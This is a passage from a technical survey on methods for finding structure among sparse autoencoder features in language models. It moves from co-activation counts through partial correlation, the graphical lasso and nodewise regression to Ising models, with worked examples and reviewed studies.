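O'Neill, Wu and colleagues (2024) had already reported smaller groups in *Disentangling Dense Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders*. They looked for feature families, each a general parent feature with several specific children, in SAEs trained on embeddings of about 272,000 astronomy abstracts and 153,000 computer science abstracts. Each embedding is one vector for a whole abstract, so the co-activation window is the entire abstract and there are no token-level firings.

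O'Neill and colleagues started from the conditional probability, discarded every link below 0.1, and built a maximum spanning tree from the rest. This tree is the set of links with the greatest total weight that connects the features without forming a loop. They then pointed each link from the more frequent feature to the less frequent one and defined a family as everything reachable from a starting feature. To find smaller families inside larger ones, they removed the parents and repeated the procedure, for three rounds in all.

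Families typically had five to seven members. In astronomy, children fired with their parent roughly 7 to 12 times as often as with one another, and in computer science about 1.2 to 3.5 times as often. This fits a pattern in which children replace each other while each combines with the parent, although the parent's higher firing rate would produce part of the difference anyway. Between 23% and 41% of features belonged to a family that met the paper's standard for interpretability. Because the tree cannot contain a loop, it would have to break a ring of neighbouring features, such as overlapping features around a circle of hues, at an arbitrary point.

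In *Compositionality and Ambiguity* (December 2024), Clarke, Hardik Bhatnagar and Joseph Bloom studied the language models GPT-2 small and Gemma-2-2b. They scored pairs of features from the same layer with the Jaccard index and extracted groups that often fire together, some of them arranged as a hub with spokes. In *Features that Fire Together Wire Together*, Clarke (2024) gives the days of the week and a token's position within a web address as examples of what such groups jointly represent.

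Features co-occurred more often than chance even in large SAEs, but clusters of co-occurring features became smaller and rarer as the dictionary grew. Clarke attributes this to feature splitting. A small dictionary may need two broad features to describe something that a larger dictionary covers with one narrow feature. Counting co-activations in a larger dictionary can therefore make a concept look less like a group of features, even though the language model is the same.

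It is less clear whether the clusters are needed to understand the features. The abstract for the October 2024 talk *Features that Fire Together Wire Together* reports that only some of the clusters make sense if one looks at their features separately. Clarke's project summary, *SAE Latent Co-occurrence*, makes the milder claim that the features remain largely interpretable on their own, even within clusters.

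### The case for stopping at counts

Counting co-activations takes little compute or memory. A token with 64 active features contributes 2,016 pairs, so a million tokens require about two billion additions. The joint counts for all 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 features fit in about two gigabytes. The other three cells of each pair's two-by-two table follow from the joint count and the two features' firing rates. Each pair's estimate does not depend on the others, so adding a feature leaves earlier results unchanged.

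Balcells, Lerner and colleagues (2024), in *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs*, computed the Jaccard index, the correlation of activation strengths and both conditional probabilities for about six billion pairs of features in adjacent layers of GPT-2 small, using 10 million tokens. A community detection algorithm then found groups of features with related meanings. Many were chains in which nearly the same feature recurs from layer to layer. One chain responds to panic and fear through six layers, and each feature's correlation with the next is at least 0.96. The conditional probabilities also revealed combinations resembling logic gates. For example, a layer-2 feature for Estonia almost never fired unless two layer-1 features were also active, one for places in the Baltic region and one for place names, especially in Estonia.

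Balcells and colleagues found that using 100 million tokens instead of 10 million made almost no difference to their similarity matrices as a whole, but they warn that an individual link may be spurious if it rests on fewer than about ten joint firings. Two independent features that each fire on 200 tokens in a million would need about 250 million tokens to fire together ten times.

In a small comparison by Bhalla and colleagues covering nine features, conditional co-activation separated three known concepts about as cleanly as an Ising model, which is a more elaborate method. Counts may well be enough to sort a dictionary by subject, find a general feature's children or trace a feature through the layers. To justify a more complicated method, researchers would have to show that it finds groups that counting misses or removes links that counting gets wrong.

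### Direct and indirect association

Some links inferred from counts are wrong, and no choice of formula can correct this. In 100 million tokens of the corpus with football articles, the referee and penalty features each fire 10,000 times and fire together 100 times. If they were independent, we would expect one joint firing. Their odds ratio is 102. All of this association comes from the topic, since within the million football tokens the two features are independent, with an odds ratio of exactly 1.

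A second corpus could have no football articles but a direct dependence between the features, with the penalty feature a hundred times more likely to fire on tokens where the referee feature fires. The four counts would be the same as in the first corpus, with 100 joint firings, 9,900 firings of each feature alone, and neither feature firing on the remaining tokens. The Jaccard index, phi, PMI and every other measure computed from these counts alone would therefore also be the same. Distinguishing this direct dependence from the indirect one in the first corpus requires including a third variable in the calculation.

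In a large dictionary, this error affects many pairs. If a hundred features respond to football and are independent once the topic is known, then given enough text all 4,950 pairs among them will show a positive association. The structure that produced the data needs only a hundred links, one from the topic to each feature. An algorithm that looks for densely linked sets will report all hundred features as one group. Within that group, a handful of features that describe the same thing, such as the stages of a penalty shoot-out, are hard to pick out because the features around them are also linked.

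Some of these associations reflect the corpus more than the language model. *Interpretable Embeddings with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) uses this to expose biases and artefacts in datasets by searching for unexpected correlations between features. Bhalla and colleagues distinguish features that co-activate because they represent parts of one structure from features whose separate concepts merely tend to appear together in text, but a raw count includes both.

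Even a direct association between two features would not show that they belong to the same functional group. Winnicki and colleagues found a link between a feature labelled "yellow" and one labelled "national parks", but the sentences that produced it were mostly about Yellowstone. The link would probably remain after controlling for topic, because the place name can activate both features wherever it appears. To interpret the link, Winnicki and colleagues compared sentences in which both features were present with sentences in which only one was.

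In the corpus with football articles, splitting the tokens once, by a general football feature, brings the odds ratio for the referee and penalty features down to 1, provided the football feature tracks the topic accurately. Splitting by an irrelevant feature would leave the ratio near 102, so the analyst has to know in advance which feature to split by.

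## Partial correlation and the graphical lasso

Partial correlation controls for all the other measured features at once, so there is no need to choose one to split by. It does this with linear regression, so its reliability depends on how well a linear model fits features that are usually zero.

### From residuals to the precision matrix

Peng, Wang and colleagues (2008), in *Partial Correlation Estimation by Joint Sparse Regression Models*, define the partial correlation of two variables as the correlation of their prediction errors, or residuals. For features $i$ and $j$, one predicts each feature's activation from the remaining $m-2$ features by least squares, then correlates the two sets of residuals. If the other features account for the whole association between $i$ and $j$, the residuals are uncorrelated.

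Separate regressions for all 537 million pairs in a dictionary of 32,768 features would be impractical, but a single matrix inverse gives the same answers. Let $P$ stand for the pair and $R$ for the rest. The pair's residuals have the covariance matrix

$$\Sigma_{PP} - \Sigma_{PR}\,\Sigma_{RR}^{-1}\,\Sigma_{RP}$$

where the first term is the pair's own covariance matrix and the second is the part that the other features predict. Now let $\Theta = \Sigma^{-1}$, the precision matrix. By a standard identity for matrices divided into blocks, the expression above is the inverse of the two-by-two block $\Theta_{PP}$, which is

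$$\frac{1}{\Theta_{ii}\Theta_{jj}-\Theta_{ij}^2}\begin{pmatrix}\Theta_{jj} & -\Theta_{ij}\\ -\Theta_{ij} & \Theta_{ii}\end{pmatrix}$$

Dividing the off-diagonal entry by the square root of the product of the diagonal ones gives the partial correlation:

$$r_{ij\,|\,\text{rest}} = -\frac{\Theta_{ij}}{\sqrt{\Theta_{ii}\,\Theta_{jj}}}$$

A zero in the precision matrix means a partial correlation of zero. A partial correlation network is a graph with a link for every non-zero entry.

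### One topic and two features

Suppose a topic feature T fires on 10% of tokens. Features A and B each fire with probability 0.5 when T is on and 0.01 when it is off, independently of one another in both cases. A and B then each fire on 5.9% of all tokens and fire together on 2.5%, against 0.35% if they were independent. Their phi coefficient is 0.39. The covariance matrix of A, B and T, in that order, has no zeros, but its inverse does:

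$$\Sigma = \begin{pmatrix}0.0555 & 0.0216 & 0.0441\\ 0.0216 & 0.0555 & 0.0441\\ 0.0441 & 0.0441 & 0.0900\end{pmatrix}, \qquad \Theta = \begin{pmatrix}29.5 & 0 & -14.5\\ 0 & 29.5 & -14.5\\ -14.5 & -14.5 & 25.3\end{pmatrix}$$

The partial correlation of A and B is exactly 0, while that of each with T is 0.53.

The regressions show why. The best linear prediction of A from T is $0.01 + 0.49\,T$, which equals A's true firing probability both when T is on (0.5) and when it is off (0.01). The residual is therefore only the chance variation among tokens with the same value of T, and within each of these groups A and B are independent. T has a variance of 0.09, so it accounts for the entire covariance of A and B, $0.49^2 \times 0.09 = 0.0216$. If the dictionary had no feature for the topic, we could not subtract this contribution, and the correlation of 0.39 would remain.

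### Exclusive features and large groups

Partial correlation can also reveal mutual exclusion that barely shows in ordinary correlation. Suppose a general weekday feature fires on seven tokens in a thousand, and each of seven day features fires on a different seventh of those. Monday and Tuesday have a correlation of −0.001. Their partial correlation given the weekday feature is −1/6, the same as their correlation among weekday tokens. The Monday residual is 6/7 on tokens for Monday, −1/7 on tokens for other days and zero everywhere else, so tokens that name no day contribute nothing to the partial correlation.

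If we hold the other five days fixed along with the general feature, any remaining weekday token must be Monday or Tuesday. The two residuals are then exact opposites, so the covariance matrix of all eight features has no inverse. A real weekday feature would make some errors, which would prevent the exact singularity, but the partial correlation could still be far stronger than −1/6.

Conditioning on everything has the opposite effect on large groups of features that fire together. If $n$ features all have the same correlation $r$ with one another, each pair's partial correlation given the rest is

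$$\frac{r}{1+(n-2)\,r}$$

With $r = 0.5$, the partial correlation between two members is 0.33 for a group of three, 0.10 for ten and 0.01 for a hundred. It falls as the group grows because the other members already predict most of what any two have in common. A fixed cutoff on partial correlation could therefore keep the small groups in a dictionary and break up the large ones, even though the correlations within them are equally strong.

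### The graphical lasso

The true covariance matrix is unknown, and inverting the sample covariance matrix $\hat\Sigma$ works badly. With fewer tokens than features it has no inverse. With more tokens, sampling noise makes almost every entry of the inverse non-zero, which links every feature to every other. The graphical lasso instead searches for a sparse precision matrix. In the form that Bogdan, Chojecki and colleagues (2025) give in *Identifying Network Hubs with the Partial Correlation Graphical Lasso*, it solves

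$$\min_{\Theta}\; -\log\det\Theta + \operatorname{tr}(\hat\Sigma\,\Theta) + \lambda \sum_{i\neq j} |\Theta_{ij}|$$

over positive definite matrices. The first two terms measure how badly $\Theta$ fits the data if the variables are Gaussian, and on their own they are smallest at $\hat\Sigma^{-1}$. The last term adds a cost for each off-diagonal entry in proportion to its absolute size.

At the minimum, the fitted covariance matrix $\hat\Theta^{-1}$ differs from $\hat\Sigma$ by at most $\lambda$ in each off-diagonal entry, and $\hat\Theta_{ij}$ can be non-zero only where the difference is exactly $\lambda$. The penalty therefore removes links that the data support only weakly and shrinks the rest.

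This shrinkage can create false links even with unlimited data. In the topic example, with every feature rescaled to a variance of 1, the graph is empty above $\lambda = 0.62$ and correct between 0.25 and 0.62, with T linked to A and to B. Below 0.25, a false link between A and B appears. At $\lambda = 0.1$, the partial correlation of T with A falls from 0.53 to 0.46, so the fitted links through T no longer reproduce the correlation of A and B to within the tolerance. A small direct link, with a partial correlation of 0.02, accounts for the rest. Loh and Wainwright (2013), in *Structure estimation for discrete graphical models*, prove that the graphical lasso can recover certain graphs from on/off data. Their procedure discards small entries at the end, and their proof assumes a limit on how strongly the absent links are correlated with the true ones.

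The scale of each feature also matters, because the penalty applies to the raw entries of $\Theta$. An on/off feature that fires on one token in 10,000 has about a hundredth of the variance of one that fires on one token in 100. For the same partial correlation, the entry linking two of the rarer features is therefore about a hundred times larger than the entry linking two of the more common ones, and so is its penalty. Rescaling every feature to the same variance removes this difference, but equal partial correlations can still receive different penalties. Bogdan and colleagues give a three-variable example in which the entries 1, 2 and 3 correspond to partial correlations of −0.5, −0.4 and −0.3, so the weakest relation receives the largest penalty. They study a version that penalises the partial correlations themselves. It does better on graphs with hubs, which are nodes linked to many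 others, as a topic feature would be. However, the problem is no longer convex and may have several local minima.

Computation limits the graphical lasso to fairly small dictionaries. *Topology Identification and Inference over Graphs* (Mateos, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports that current algorithms solve sparse problems with thousands of variables within a few minutes. Running time grows with the cube of the number of variables, so 32,768 features take about 4,000 times as long as 2,048.

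### Nodewise regression

Nodewise regression replaces the one large problem with a separate regression for each feature. Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2006) proposed it in *High-dimensional graphs and variable selection with the Lasso* under the name neighbourhood selection. For each feature $i$, with activations centred on their means, one solves

$$\min_{\beta_i}\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\Big(z_{ti} - \sum_{j\neq i}\beta_{ij}\,z_{tj}\Big)^2 + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|\beta_{ij}|$$

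This is an ordinary lasso, which is least squares with a penalty on the absolute size of the coefficients. Without the penalty and with unlimited data, $\beta_{ij} = -\Theta_{ij}/\Theta_{ii}$, so a coefficient is zero exactly when the matching entry of the precision matrix is zero. With the penalty, the features that keep non-zero coefficients are the estimated neighbours of $i$.

In the topic example, nodewise regression finds the correct graph at every penalty between 0 and 0.62. When it predicts A, the penalty shrinks T's coefficient and leaves a little of A's association with T unexplained. B is correlated with that remainder, but too weakly for the penalty to let its coefficient become nonzero. Splitting the problem can therefore improve the graph as well as save time.

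The separate regressions can disagree. B may be among A's neighbours when A is not among B's, and the two coefficients may even have opposite signs. An analyst can keep links found by either regression or only those found by both. Another problem, according to Peng and colleagues, is that using one penalty for every regression puts about equal effort into each neighbourhood, although a hub has many more neighbours than other nodes. They fit all the regressions jointly with a single parameter per pair, which rules out contradictory signs. In their simulations, this method found links and hubs more accurately than either separate regressions or the graphical lasso. Dictionaries probably have hubs too, since general features and dense features fire alongside many others.

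Each regression still has tens of thousands of possible predictors, so analysts first screen them and keep only the features most correlated with the target. If features A and B are related only through a topic feature T, then $r_{AB} = r_{AT}\,r_{BT}$, which cannot exceed $r_{AT}$ in size. T therefore ranks at least as high as B among A's candidates, so the screen keeps the feature needed to explain the false link. Loh and Wainwright prove that screening is safe if every true link has a correlation above some minimum and correlations decay exponentially with distance in the graph.

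Mutually exclusive features violate the first of these conditions. A screen that keeps the strongest correlations would discard the pair Monday and Tuesday, whose correlation is −0.001, before any regression could find the −1/6. *Fast and Consistent Structure Learning in Graphical Models via Approximate Cross-Validation* (2026) shows the effect of such losses in simulations with 100 variables. With 100 samples, the screened graph lacked some true links, and no later correction could restore them. With 1,000 samples, the screened graph contained every true link, and the correction removed all the false ones. The screened graphs had too many links because the method chose the penalty by approximate cross-validation, which favours good prediction and tends to admit unnecessary predictors.

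### What a zero means for on/off features

If the data are Gaussian, a partial correlation of zero means that the two variables are independent given the others. Dictionary features are far from Gaussian, so a zero means only that the two features' residuals are uncorrelated after linear regression on the other features.

Loh and Wainwright worked out when this distinction matters for on/off variables. They consider the graph in which two variables are linked unless they are independent given all the others. If this graph is a tree, meaning it has no loops, the precision matrix has zeros exactly where links are absent, apart from rare coincidences in the parameters. This covers the topic example, where T is the only route between A and B. The same correspondence holds for some graphs with loops. Even where it fails, the precision matrix has a zero for any two variables that can be disconnected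 by removing a single node.

The correspondence between conditional independence and zeros in the precision matrix can fail for four on/off variables arranged in a ring. In Loh and Wainwright's example, each variable is linked to its two neighbours, so opposite corners are independent given the other two variables, but every entry of the precision matrix is non-zero. The error in this example is small. With their parameters, the partial correlation is 0.10 between neighbours and 0.003 between opposite corners.

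The spurious partial correlation can be larger when two topics overlap. Suppose topic features T and U each fire on 10% of tokens, independently. Given the topics, A and B fire independently, each with probability 0.5 if at least one topic is present and 0.01 otherwise. Their phi coefficient is 0.40, and their partial correlation given both topics is 0.034 rather than 0. A linear regression adds the effects of the two topics, so it predicts a firing probability near 1 when both are present, although the true probability is still 0.5. This error occurs for A and B on the same tokens, so their residuals are correlated. Partial correlation still removes more than 90% of the association, but in a million independent tokens 0.034 is about 34 standard errors from zero, and collecting more text makes the false link more statistically significant.

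Adding the product $T \times U$ as a predictor makes the partial correlation exactly zero again. Loh and Wainwright prove a general version of this remedy, in which the covariance matrix includes products of variables as well as the variables themselves. Choosing the right products requires knowing something about the graph, and a dictionary of 32,768 features has 537 million pairwise products alone. Their practical method first screens for each variable's candidate neighbours, then adds products of those candidates.

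Features can also be dependent when their partial correlations are zero. Suppose A and B each fire on half of all tokens, independently, and C fires when exactly one of them does. Any two of the three determine the third, yet every correlation and every partial correlation is zero. Methods based on pairs of features cannot detect this kind of relation, and neither can an Ising model, because it includes only pairwise terms.

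### Firing and strength together

Partial correlation can fail to correct for a topic if it uses only the topic feature's activation strength and not its on/off state. In the one-topic example, suppose that when T fires, its activation is 1 or 9 with equal probability, and that A and B depend only on whether T fires. The partial correlation of A and B given T's activation is then 0.21 instead of 0. This happens because A and B each fire with probability 0.01 when T's activation is 0 and 0.5 when it is 1 or 9, and no straight line fits those three points. Adding T's on/off state as a second predictor brings the partial correlation back to 0.

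Geneticists have a similar problem with measurements from single cells, where a gene is often undetectable in one cell and abundant in the next. McDavid, Gottardo and colleagues (2016), in *Graphical Models for Zero-Inflated Single Cell Gene Expression*, address it with a hurdle model, which treats whether a value is non-zero and how large it is as separate but related questions. For a vector $y$ of expression levels and a vector $v$ marking which of them are non-zero, the model is

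$$\log f(y) = v^{\top} G\,v + v^{\top} H\,y - \tfrac{1}{2}\,y^{\top} K\,y - C$$

where $C$ is a constant that makes the probabilities add up to 1. The matrix $G$ relates one gene's on/off state to another's, $K$ relates their levels, and $H$ relates one gene's state to the other's level. Because $H$ need not be symmetric, each pair of genes $a$ and $b$ has four parameters, and they are conditionally independent only if

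$$G_{ab} = H_{ab} = H_{ba} = K_{ab} = 0$$

Computing $C$ requires a sum over every possible combination of active genes, so McDavid and colleagues use a nodewise method instead. They fit each gene given all the others, with a penalty that removes a pair's four parameters together. They also rescale the penalty, because changes in the odds and level of expression have different units.

In their simulations, the hurdle model found more true links than Gaussian or on/off methods when the data had both kinds of dependence. When only the on/off states were related, a plain on/off model did better because it had fewer parameters to estimate. In measurements of 4,431 transcripts from mouse immune cells, the Gaussian and on/off networks shared only 0.08% of possible links at larger network sizes, while the hurdle network shared 21% with the Gaussian one and 1% with the on/off one. Some of this disagreement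 is probably noise, since there were only 65 cells. Still, a graph of which features fire may not resemble a graph of how strongly they fire.

The hurdle model's Gaussian part allows negative values, which SAE activations usually cannot take, so the model would need some adjustment for dictionary features. *Directed Graphical Models and Causal Discovery for Zero-Inflated Data* (Yu, Drton and Shojaie, 2020) extends the hurdle model to directed graphs. It shows that, under an additional assumption, one can identify the direction of each link from data with many zeros, which is generally not possible with Gaussian data.

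McDavid and colleagues also explain why measurements pooled from many cells can mislead. If two genes are independent given a third in each cell, they are generally no longer independent given the third once the counts from even two cells are added together. Windows of text can have the same effect. In the one-topic example, grouping independent tokens into windows of 20 and counting a feature as on if it fires anywhere in the window raises the partial correlation of A and B given T from 0 to about 0.10. This happens because T's on/off state now shows only whether the topic occurred in the window, not on how many tokens, and both A and B depend on that number.

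### Graphs of SAE features

In 2026, a forum post titled *Preliminary Results on Building Graphs from SAEs* applied nodewise regression to a Gemma Scope SAE with about 131,000 features at layer 10 of Gemma 2 27B. The text came from FineWeb, a large collection of web pages, and about 134 features were active per token on average.

The procedure first correlated the features over 200 activation samples per feature and kept each feature's strongest candidates. It then ran a lasso for every feature and kept a link between two features only if it appeared in both their regressions. The author repeated this on 30 random resamples of the data. Each resample had a matching null trial, which shuffled each feature's activations separately to remove every relation between features.

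Null trials matter because a dictionary this large has 8.6 billion pairs. Even a test with a false-positive rate of one in a million would produce thousands of false links. The post compares how often links recurred across the 30 resamples with how often this happened by chance:

| Resamples in which a link appeared | Links observed | Links expected by chance |
|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 204,609 | 196,273 |
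| At least 2 | 57,047 | 1,981 |
| At least 3 | 31,429 | 110 |
| At least 5 | 15,165 | 1 |
| At least 10 | 5,286 | 0 |
| All 30 | 302 | 0 |

A single appearance is very weak evidence for a link, since an estimated 96% of such links are due to chance. Requiring a second appearance lowers the estimated share of false links to 3.5%. Both estimates use only one shuffled trial per resample.

The author inspected only the 302 links that appeared every time, which connect 227 features. Many of them form tiny groups, mostly near-duplicates with similar directions. Five somewhat larger groups have clear grammatical themes:

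- possessive pronouns (nine features)
- forms of "to be" with descriptive context (nine)
- "which", "who" or "that" followed by a verb (seven)
- "has been" (five)
- negations such as "not" and "didn't" (five)

Another 98 features form one large connected component. Community detection divided it into less coherent sets, such as one for names and places and another that mixes apostrophes, dates and legal citations. Many sets had a feature that did not fit the theme, and some had no clear theme.

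The author describes the work as a proof of concept and gives several reasons for caution. The activations are not Gaussian, so the graph only approximates conditional dependence. The limits of the initial correlation screen also apply to the graph. Stability across resamples of one dataset does not show that the features correspond to anything in the language model. Requiring a link to appear all 30 times leaves very few links, and the surviving groups are mostly basic grammar. The method also has several settings that need more systematic tuning.

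The null trials also can't distinguish direct from indirect association, because shuffling removes both. A link between two features that merely share a topic would pass this test as easily as a direct link would. The comparison therefore shows that the linked features are related, but not that the regressions removed the relations due to other features. Testing whether they did would require artificial data in which features share topics but have no direct links.

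*Conditional Dependence Structure in Sparse Autoencoder Features* (ICML 2026) uses a similar combination of screening, nodewise lasso and resampled nulls. It compares graphs of Gemma Scope features built from FineWeb with graphs built from WMDP-bio, biology text associated with a hazardous-knowledge benchmark. The graphs are sparse, stable under resampling and modular, and many neighbourhoods link features with related meanings. Only some of the structure appears in both datasets, so a graph depends partly on the text used to build it. The paper also reports that neither decoder similarity nor raw activation correlation explains the graphs well. This is better evidence that the regressions change the result, although a graph can differ from the raw correlations without being closer to the functional groups.

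Regression can also link features in different layers, where the order of computation gives each link a direction. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (Yin, Wei and colleagues, 2026) also uses a lasso, predicting each feature in a later layer from all the features in an earlier one. On a benchmark of 17 tasks, the method recovered known circuits about as accurately as methods that intervene on the model, with much less computation. However, the benchmark tested links between the model's own components, such as attention heads. The evidence for graphs of SAE features is a qualitative case study and one application. Yin and colleagues do not treat their coefficients as causal effects. The true computation is nonlinear, and a feature missing from the regression may account for part of a link.

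## Maximum-entropy and Ising models

Partial correlation fits linear relationships to binary variables, which causes some of its false links. The Ising model is designed for binary variables. It is the probability distribution over firing patterns that matches every feature's firing rate and every pair's co-activation rate while assuming as little else as possible.

### The least committed distribution

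Many distributions share the same firing and co-activation rates. To choose among them without adding structure that nobody measured, one takes the distribution $P$ with the greatest entropy:

$$S(P) = -\sum_{s} P(s)\,\log P(s)$$

The sum runs over all possible patterns $s$. Entropy is highest when every pattern is equally likely, and each added constraint lowers the maximum possible entropy or leaves it unchanged.

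*Searching for simplicity* (Stephens, Osborne and Bialek, 2010) illustrates the idea with the four-letter words in Jane Austen's novels. If every string of four letters were equally likely, the entropy would be 18.8 bits. Matching how often each letter occurs in each position lowers it to 14.1 bits, equivalent to about 17,350 equally likely words, but the most likely strings then include non-words such as "thae" and "teae". Also matching the frequencies of letter pairs lowers it to 7.5 bits, or about 178 words. The entropy of the actual words is 6.9 bits. The pairwise model therefore accounts for 92% of the entropy difference between independent letters and the actual words, although it has no term for three or four letters at once.

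For dictionary features, let $u_i = +1$ when feature $i$ is on and $u_i = -1$ when it is off. The firing rates fix the averages of the $u_i$, and the co-activation rates then fix the averages of the products $u_i u_j$. To maximise entropy under these constraints, one attaches a multiplier $h_i$ to each average and $J_{ij}$ to each product, and a further multiplier $\mu$ to the requirement that probabilities add up to 1. Setting the derivative with respect to each $P(u)$ to zero gives

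$$-\ln P(u) - 1 + \mu + \sum_i h_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,u_i u_j = 0$$

and therefore

$$P(u) = \frac{1}{Z}\exp\Big(\sum_i h_i u_i + \sum_{i<j} J_{ij}\,u_i u_j\Big)$$

The constant $Z$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. The bias $h_i$ sets feature $i$'s general tendency to fire. The coupling $J_{ij}$ makes features $i$ and $j$ more likely to fire together when it is positive and less likely when it is negative. Physicists use the same formula, the Ising model, for magnets whose atoms point up or down.

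### What a coupling measures

Dividing the probability that feature $i$ is on by the probability that it is off, with all other features fixed, cancels $Z$ and every term that does not involve $i$:

$$\ln\frac{P(u_i=+1 \mid \text{rest})}{P(u_i=-1 \mid \text{rest})} = 2\Big(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i} J_{ij}\,u_j\Big)$$

Switching feature $j$ on changes $u_j$ from −1 to +1, which adds $4J_{ij}$ to the right-hand side. The coupling is therefore a quarter of the conditional log odds ratio, which is the log odds ratio of the two features among tokens where all other features have the same values. If the model is correct, a coupling of zero means the two features are conditionally independent.

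In the earlier example with one topic T, features A and B each fire with probability 0.5 when the topic is present and 0.01 when it is absent. The log odds of A rise from −4.6 to 0 when T switches on, so the coupling between A and T is 4.6/4, or 1.15. The coupling between A and B is zero.

When the states are written as 1 and 0, the coupling equals the log odds ratio. Some papers count each pair twice in the sum, which halves the coupling. Published values are comparable only after correcting for these conventions.

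The model assumes that a pair's conditional log odds ratio is the same regardless of which other features are active. With this assumption, there is no need to find tokens that match on every other feature. But a pair's coupling can be misleading when a third feature changes how the two are related.

### Fitting without the normalising sum

Finding the biases and couplings from data is hard because $Z$ is a sum over every possible pattern. Twenty features have about a million patterns, while a dictionary of 32,768 features has about $10^{9864}$. Counting only patterns with exactly 64 active features still leaves about $10^{200}$.

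The direct way to fit the model is to raise $J_{ij}$ when the observed average of $u_i u_j$ exceeds the model's average, and lower it otherwise, until the two agree. Calculating the model's average exactly requires summing over all patterns. It can instead be estimated by drawing random patterns from the current model, but this has to be repeated after every adjustment. *Ensemble Inhibition and Excitation in the Human Cortex* (Zanoci, Dehghani and Tegmark, 2018) fitted a model with 4,278 parameters to 92 neurons this way.

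Pseudo-likelihood avoids $Z$ by replacing the probability of the whole pattern with the product of each feature's probability given all the others. $Z$ cancels from each factor. Olsen, Whitlock and Roudi (2024) explain in *The quality and complexity of pairwise maximum entropy models* that this turns one intractable problem into a separate logistic regression for each variable. Logistic regression predicts the log odds of an event as a weighted sum, which is the form of the conditional log odds above. Each pair gets two estimates, one from each feature's regression, and Olsen and colleagues average them. In their recordings of neurons, the results hardly differed from those of the slower sampling method.

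To get a sparse graph, one adds the same kind of penalty as in the lasso, often called an L1 penalty. For feature $i$, one solves

$$\min_{h_i,\,J_i}\; \frac{1}{N}\sum_{t=1}^{N}\ln\Big(1+e^{-2u_{ti}\left(h_i+\sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}u_{tj}\right)}\Big) + \lambda\sum_{j\neq i}|J_{ij}|$$

This is nodewise regression using logistic instead of linear regression, and the same rules apply for combining a pair's two regressions.

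As with the graphical lasso, a single $\lambda$ for the whole dictionary favours common features. As $\lambda$ falls from a high value, the first coupling in each regression appears when $\lambda$ drops below four times the pair's covariance. Two features that each fire 200 times in a million tokens, always together, have a covariance of 0.0002. Two features that each fire 20,000 times and have a correlation of only 0.02 have a covariance of 0.0004, so their coupling appears first despite the much weaker correlation. Rescaling the predictors and choosing $\lambda$ separately for each regression reduces this bias.

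A common way to choose $\lambda$ is the extended Bayesian information criterion (extended BIC). For each value of $\lambda$, let $\ell_i$ be the regression's log-likelihood, meaning the log of the probability it assigns to the observed firings, and let $e_i$ be the number of non-zero couplings. One keeps the value with the lowest

$$\text{EBIC}_\gamma = -2\,\ell_i + e_i \ln N + 2\gamma\, e_i \ln(m-1)$$

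The first term favors a better fit, and the second, from the ordinary BIC, penalizes each coupling. The third increases that penalty as the number of candidates grows, because with more candidates, one is more likely to fit by chance. Setting $\gamma = 0$ gives the ordinary BIC.

For a million tokens and 32,768 features, a new coupling has to raise the log-likelihood by 6.9 under the ordinary BIC and by 12.1 when $\gamma = 0.5$. If we test unrelated candidates one at a time on independent tokens, the usual large-sample approximation predicts that the ordinary BIC would admit about seven false neighbours per feature. With $\gamma = 0.5$, it would admit about one for every 35 features. The higher threshold also makes weak true links harder to detect.

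### The mean-field link to the precision matrix

A cruder approximation connects the Ising model directly to partial correlation. Mean-field theory replaces the fluctuating states of the other features with their averages. If $\bar u_i$ is the average of $u_i$, this gives

$$\bar u_i = \tanh\Big(h_i + \sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,\bar u_j\Big), \qquad\text{or}\qquad h_i = \operatorname{artanh}(\bar u_i) - \sum_{j\neq i}J_{ij}\,\bar u_j$$

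The second form shows that changing $\bar u_j$ changes $h_i$ at the rate $-J_{ij}$. In any Ising model, changing $h_j$ changes $\bar u_i$ at a rate equal to the covariance of $u_i$ and $u_j$. The two tables of rates describe opposite directions of the same relation, so each is the inverse of the other. Writing $C$ for the covariance matrix of the $u_i$,

$$J_{ij} \approx -(C^{-1})_{ij} = -\tfrac{1}{4}\,\Theta_{ij} \qquad (i \neq j)$$

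where $\Theta$ is the precision matrix of the states coded as 1 and 0. With its sign reversed, an entry of $\Theta$ is therefore a rough estimate of the conditional log odds ratio.

For continuous variables, the correspondence is exact. *Minimax entropy* (Carcamo, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) shows that the maximum-entropy distribution with a given covariance matrix is Gaussian, and that its interactions are the entries of the precision matrix. Partial correlation and the Ising model thus apply the maximum-entropy principle to different kinds of variables.

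The approximation is rough for rare features, as the one-topic example shows. For A and T, the precision matrix gives a log odds ratio of 14.5, while the true value is 4.6. Mean-field theory works best when many weak influences act on each variable and their fluctuations average out. In this example, a single topic has a strong influence, raising a feature's firing probability from 1% to 50%.

Mean-field formulas can also fail on neurons, where correlations are weaker. *Neural subspaces, minimax entropy, and mean-field theory for networks of neurons* (Di Carlo, Mignacco and colleagues, 2025) considers a simplified Ising model in which all pairs share one coupling. The mean-field approximation limits how much the population's total activity can vary for a given average, and recordings from the retina and several regions of the mouse brain exceeded this limit. The formulas still returned parameters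 for these data, but the bias often had the wrong sign, and putting the parameters back into the equations did not reproduce the measured average.

### Two causes and a false link

Partial correlations and pairwise maximum-entropy models have led to similar results on biological data, according to *Inferring Pairwise Interactions from Biological Data Using Maximum-Entropy Probability Models*. But the two methods can differ on whether a link exists.

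Suppose topics $T_1$ and $T_2$ each occur on 10% of tokens, independently. Features A and B fire independently of each other once the topics are given, each with log odds

$$-4.6 + 2.3\,(T_1 + T_2)$$

Each feature then fires with probability 0.01 when neither topic is present, 0.09 when one is, and 0.5 when both are. A and B have a correlation of 0.11, all of it due to the topics.

The four variables follow an Ising model exactly, because the topics add to the log odds, as influences do in that model. The coupling between A and B is exactly 0. Linear regression instead assumes that influences add to the probability, but here the first topic raises the probability by 0.08 and the second raises it by a further 0.41. As in the previous section's two-topic example, this mismatch produces a false partial correlation, here about 0.033. With more than about 3,500 independent tokens, an ordinary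 significance test would typically indicate a link between A and B.

SAE features may behave more like this example than like one in which probabilities add, because a feature's pre-activation is a weighted sum of the activation vector's entries. The contributions of different concepts therefore add up before the threshold determines whether the feature fires. If the remaining variation in the pre-activation is roughly bell-shaped and independent between features, the result is close to adding log odds.

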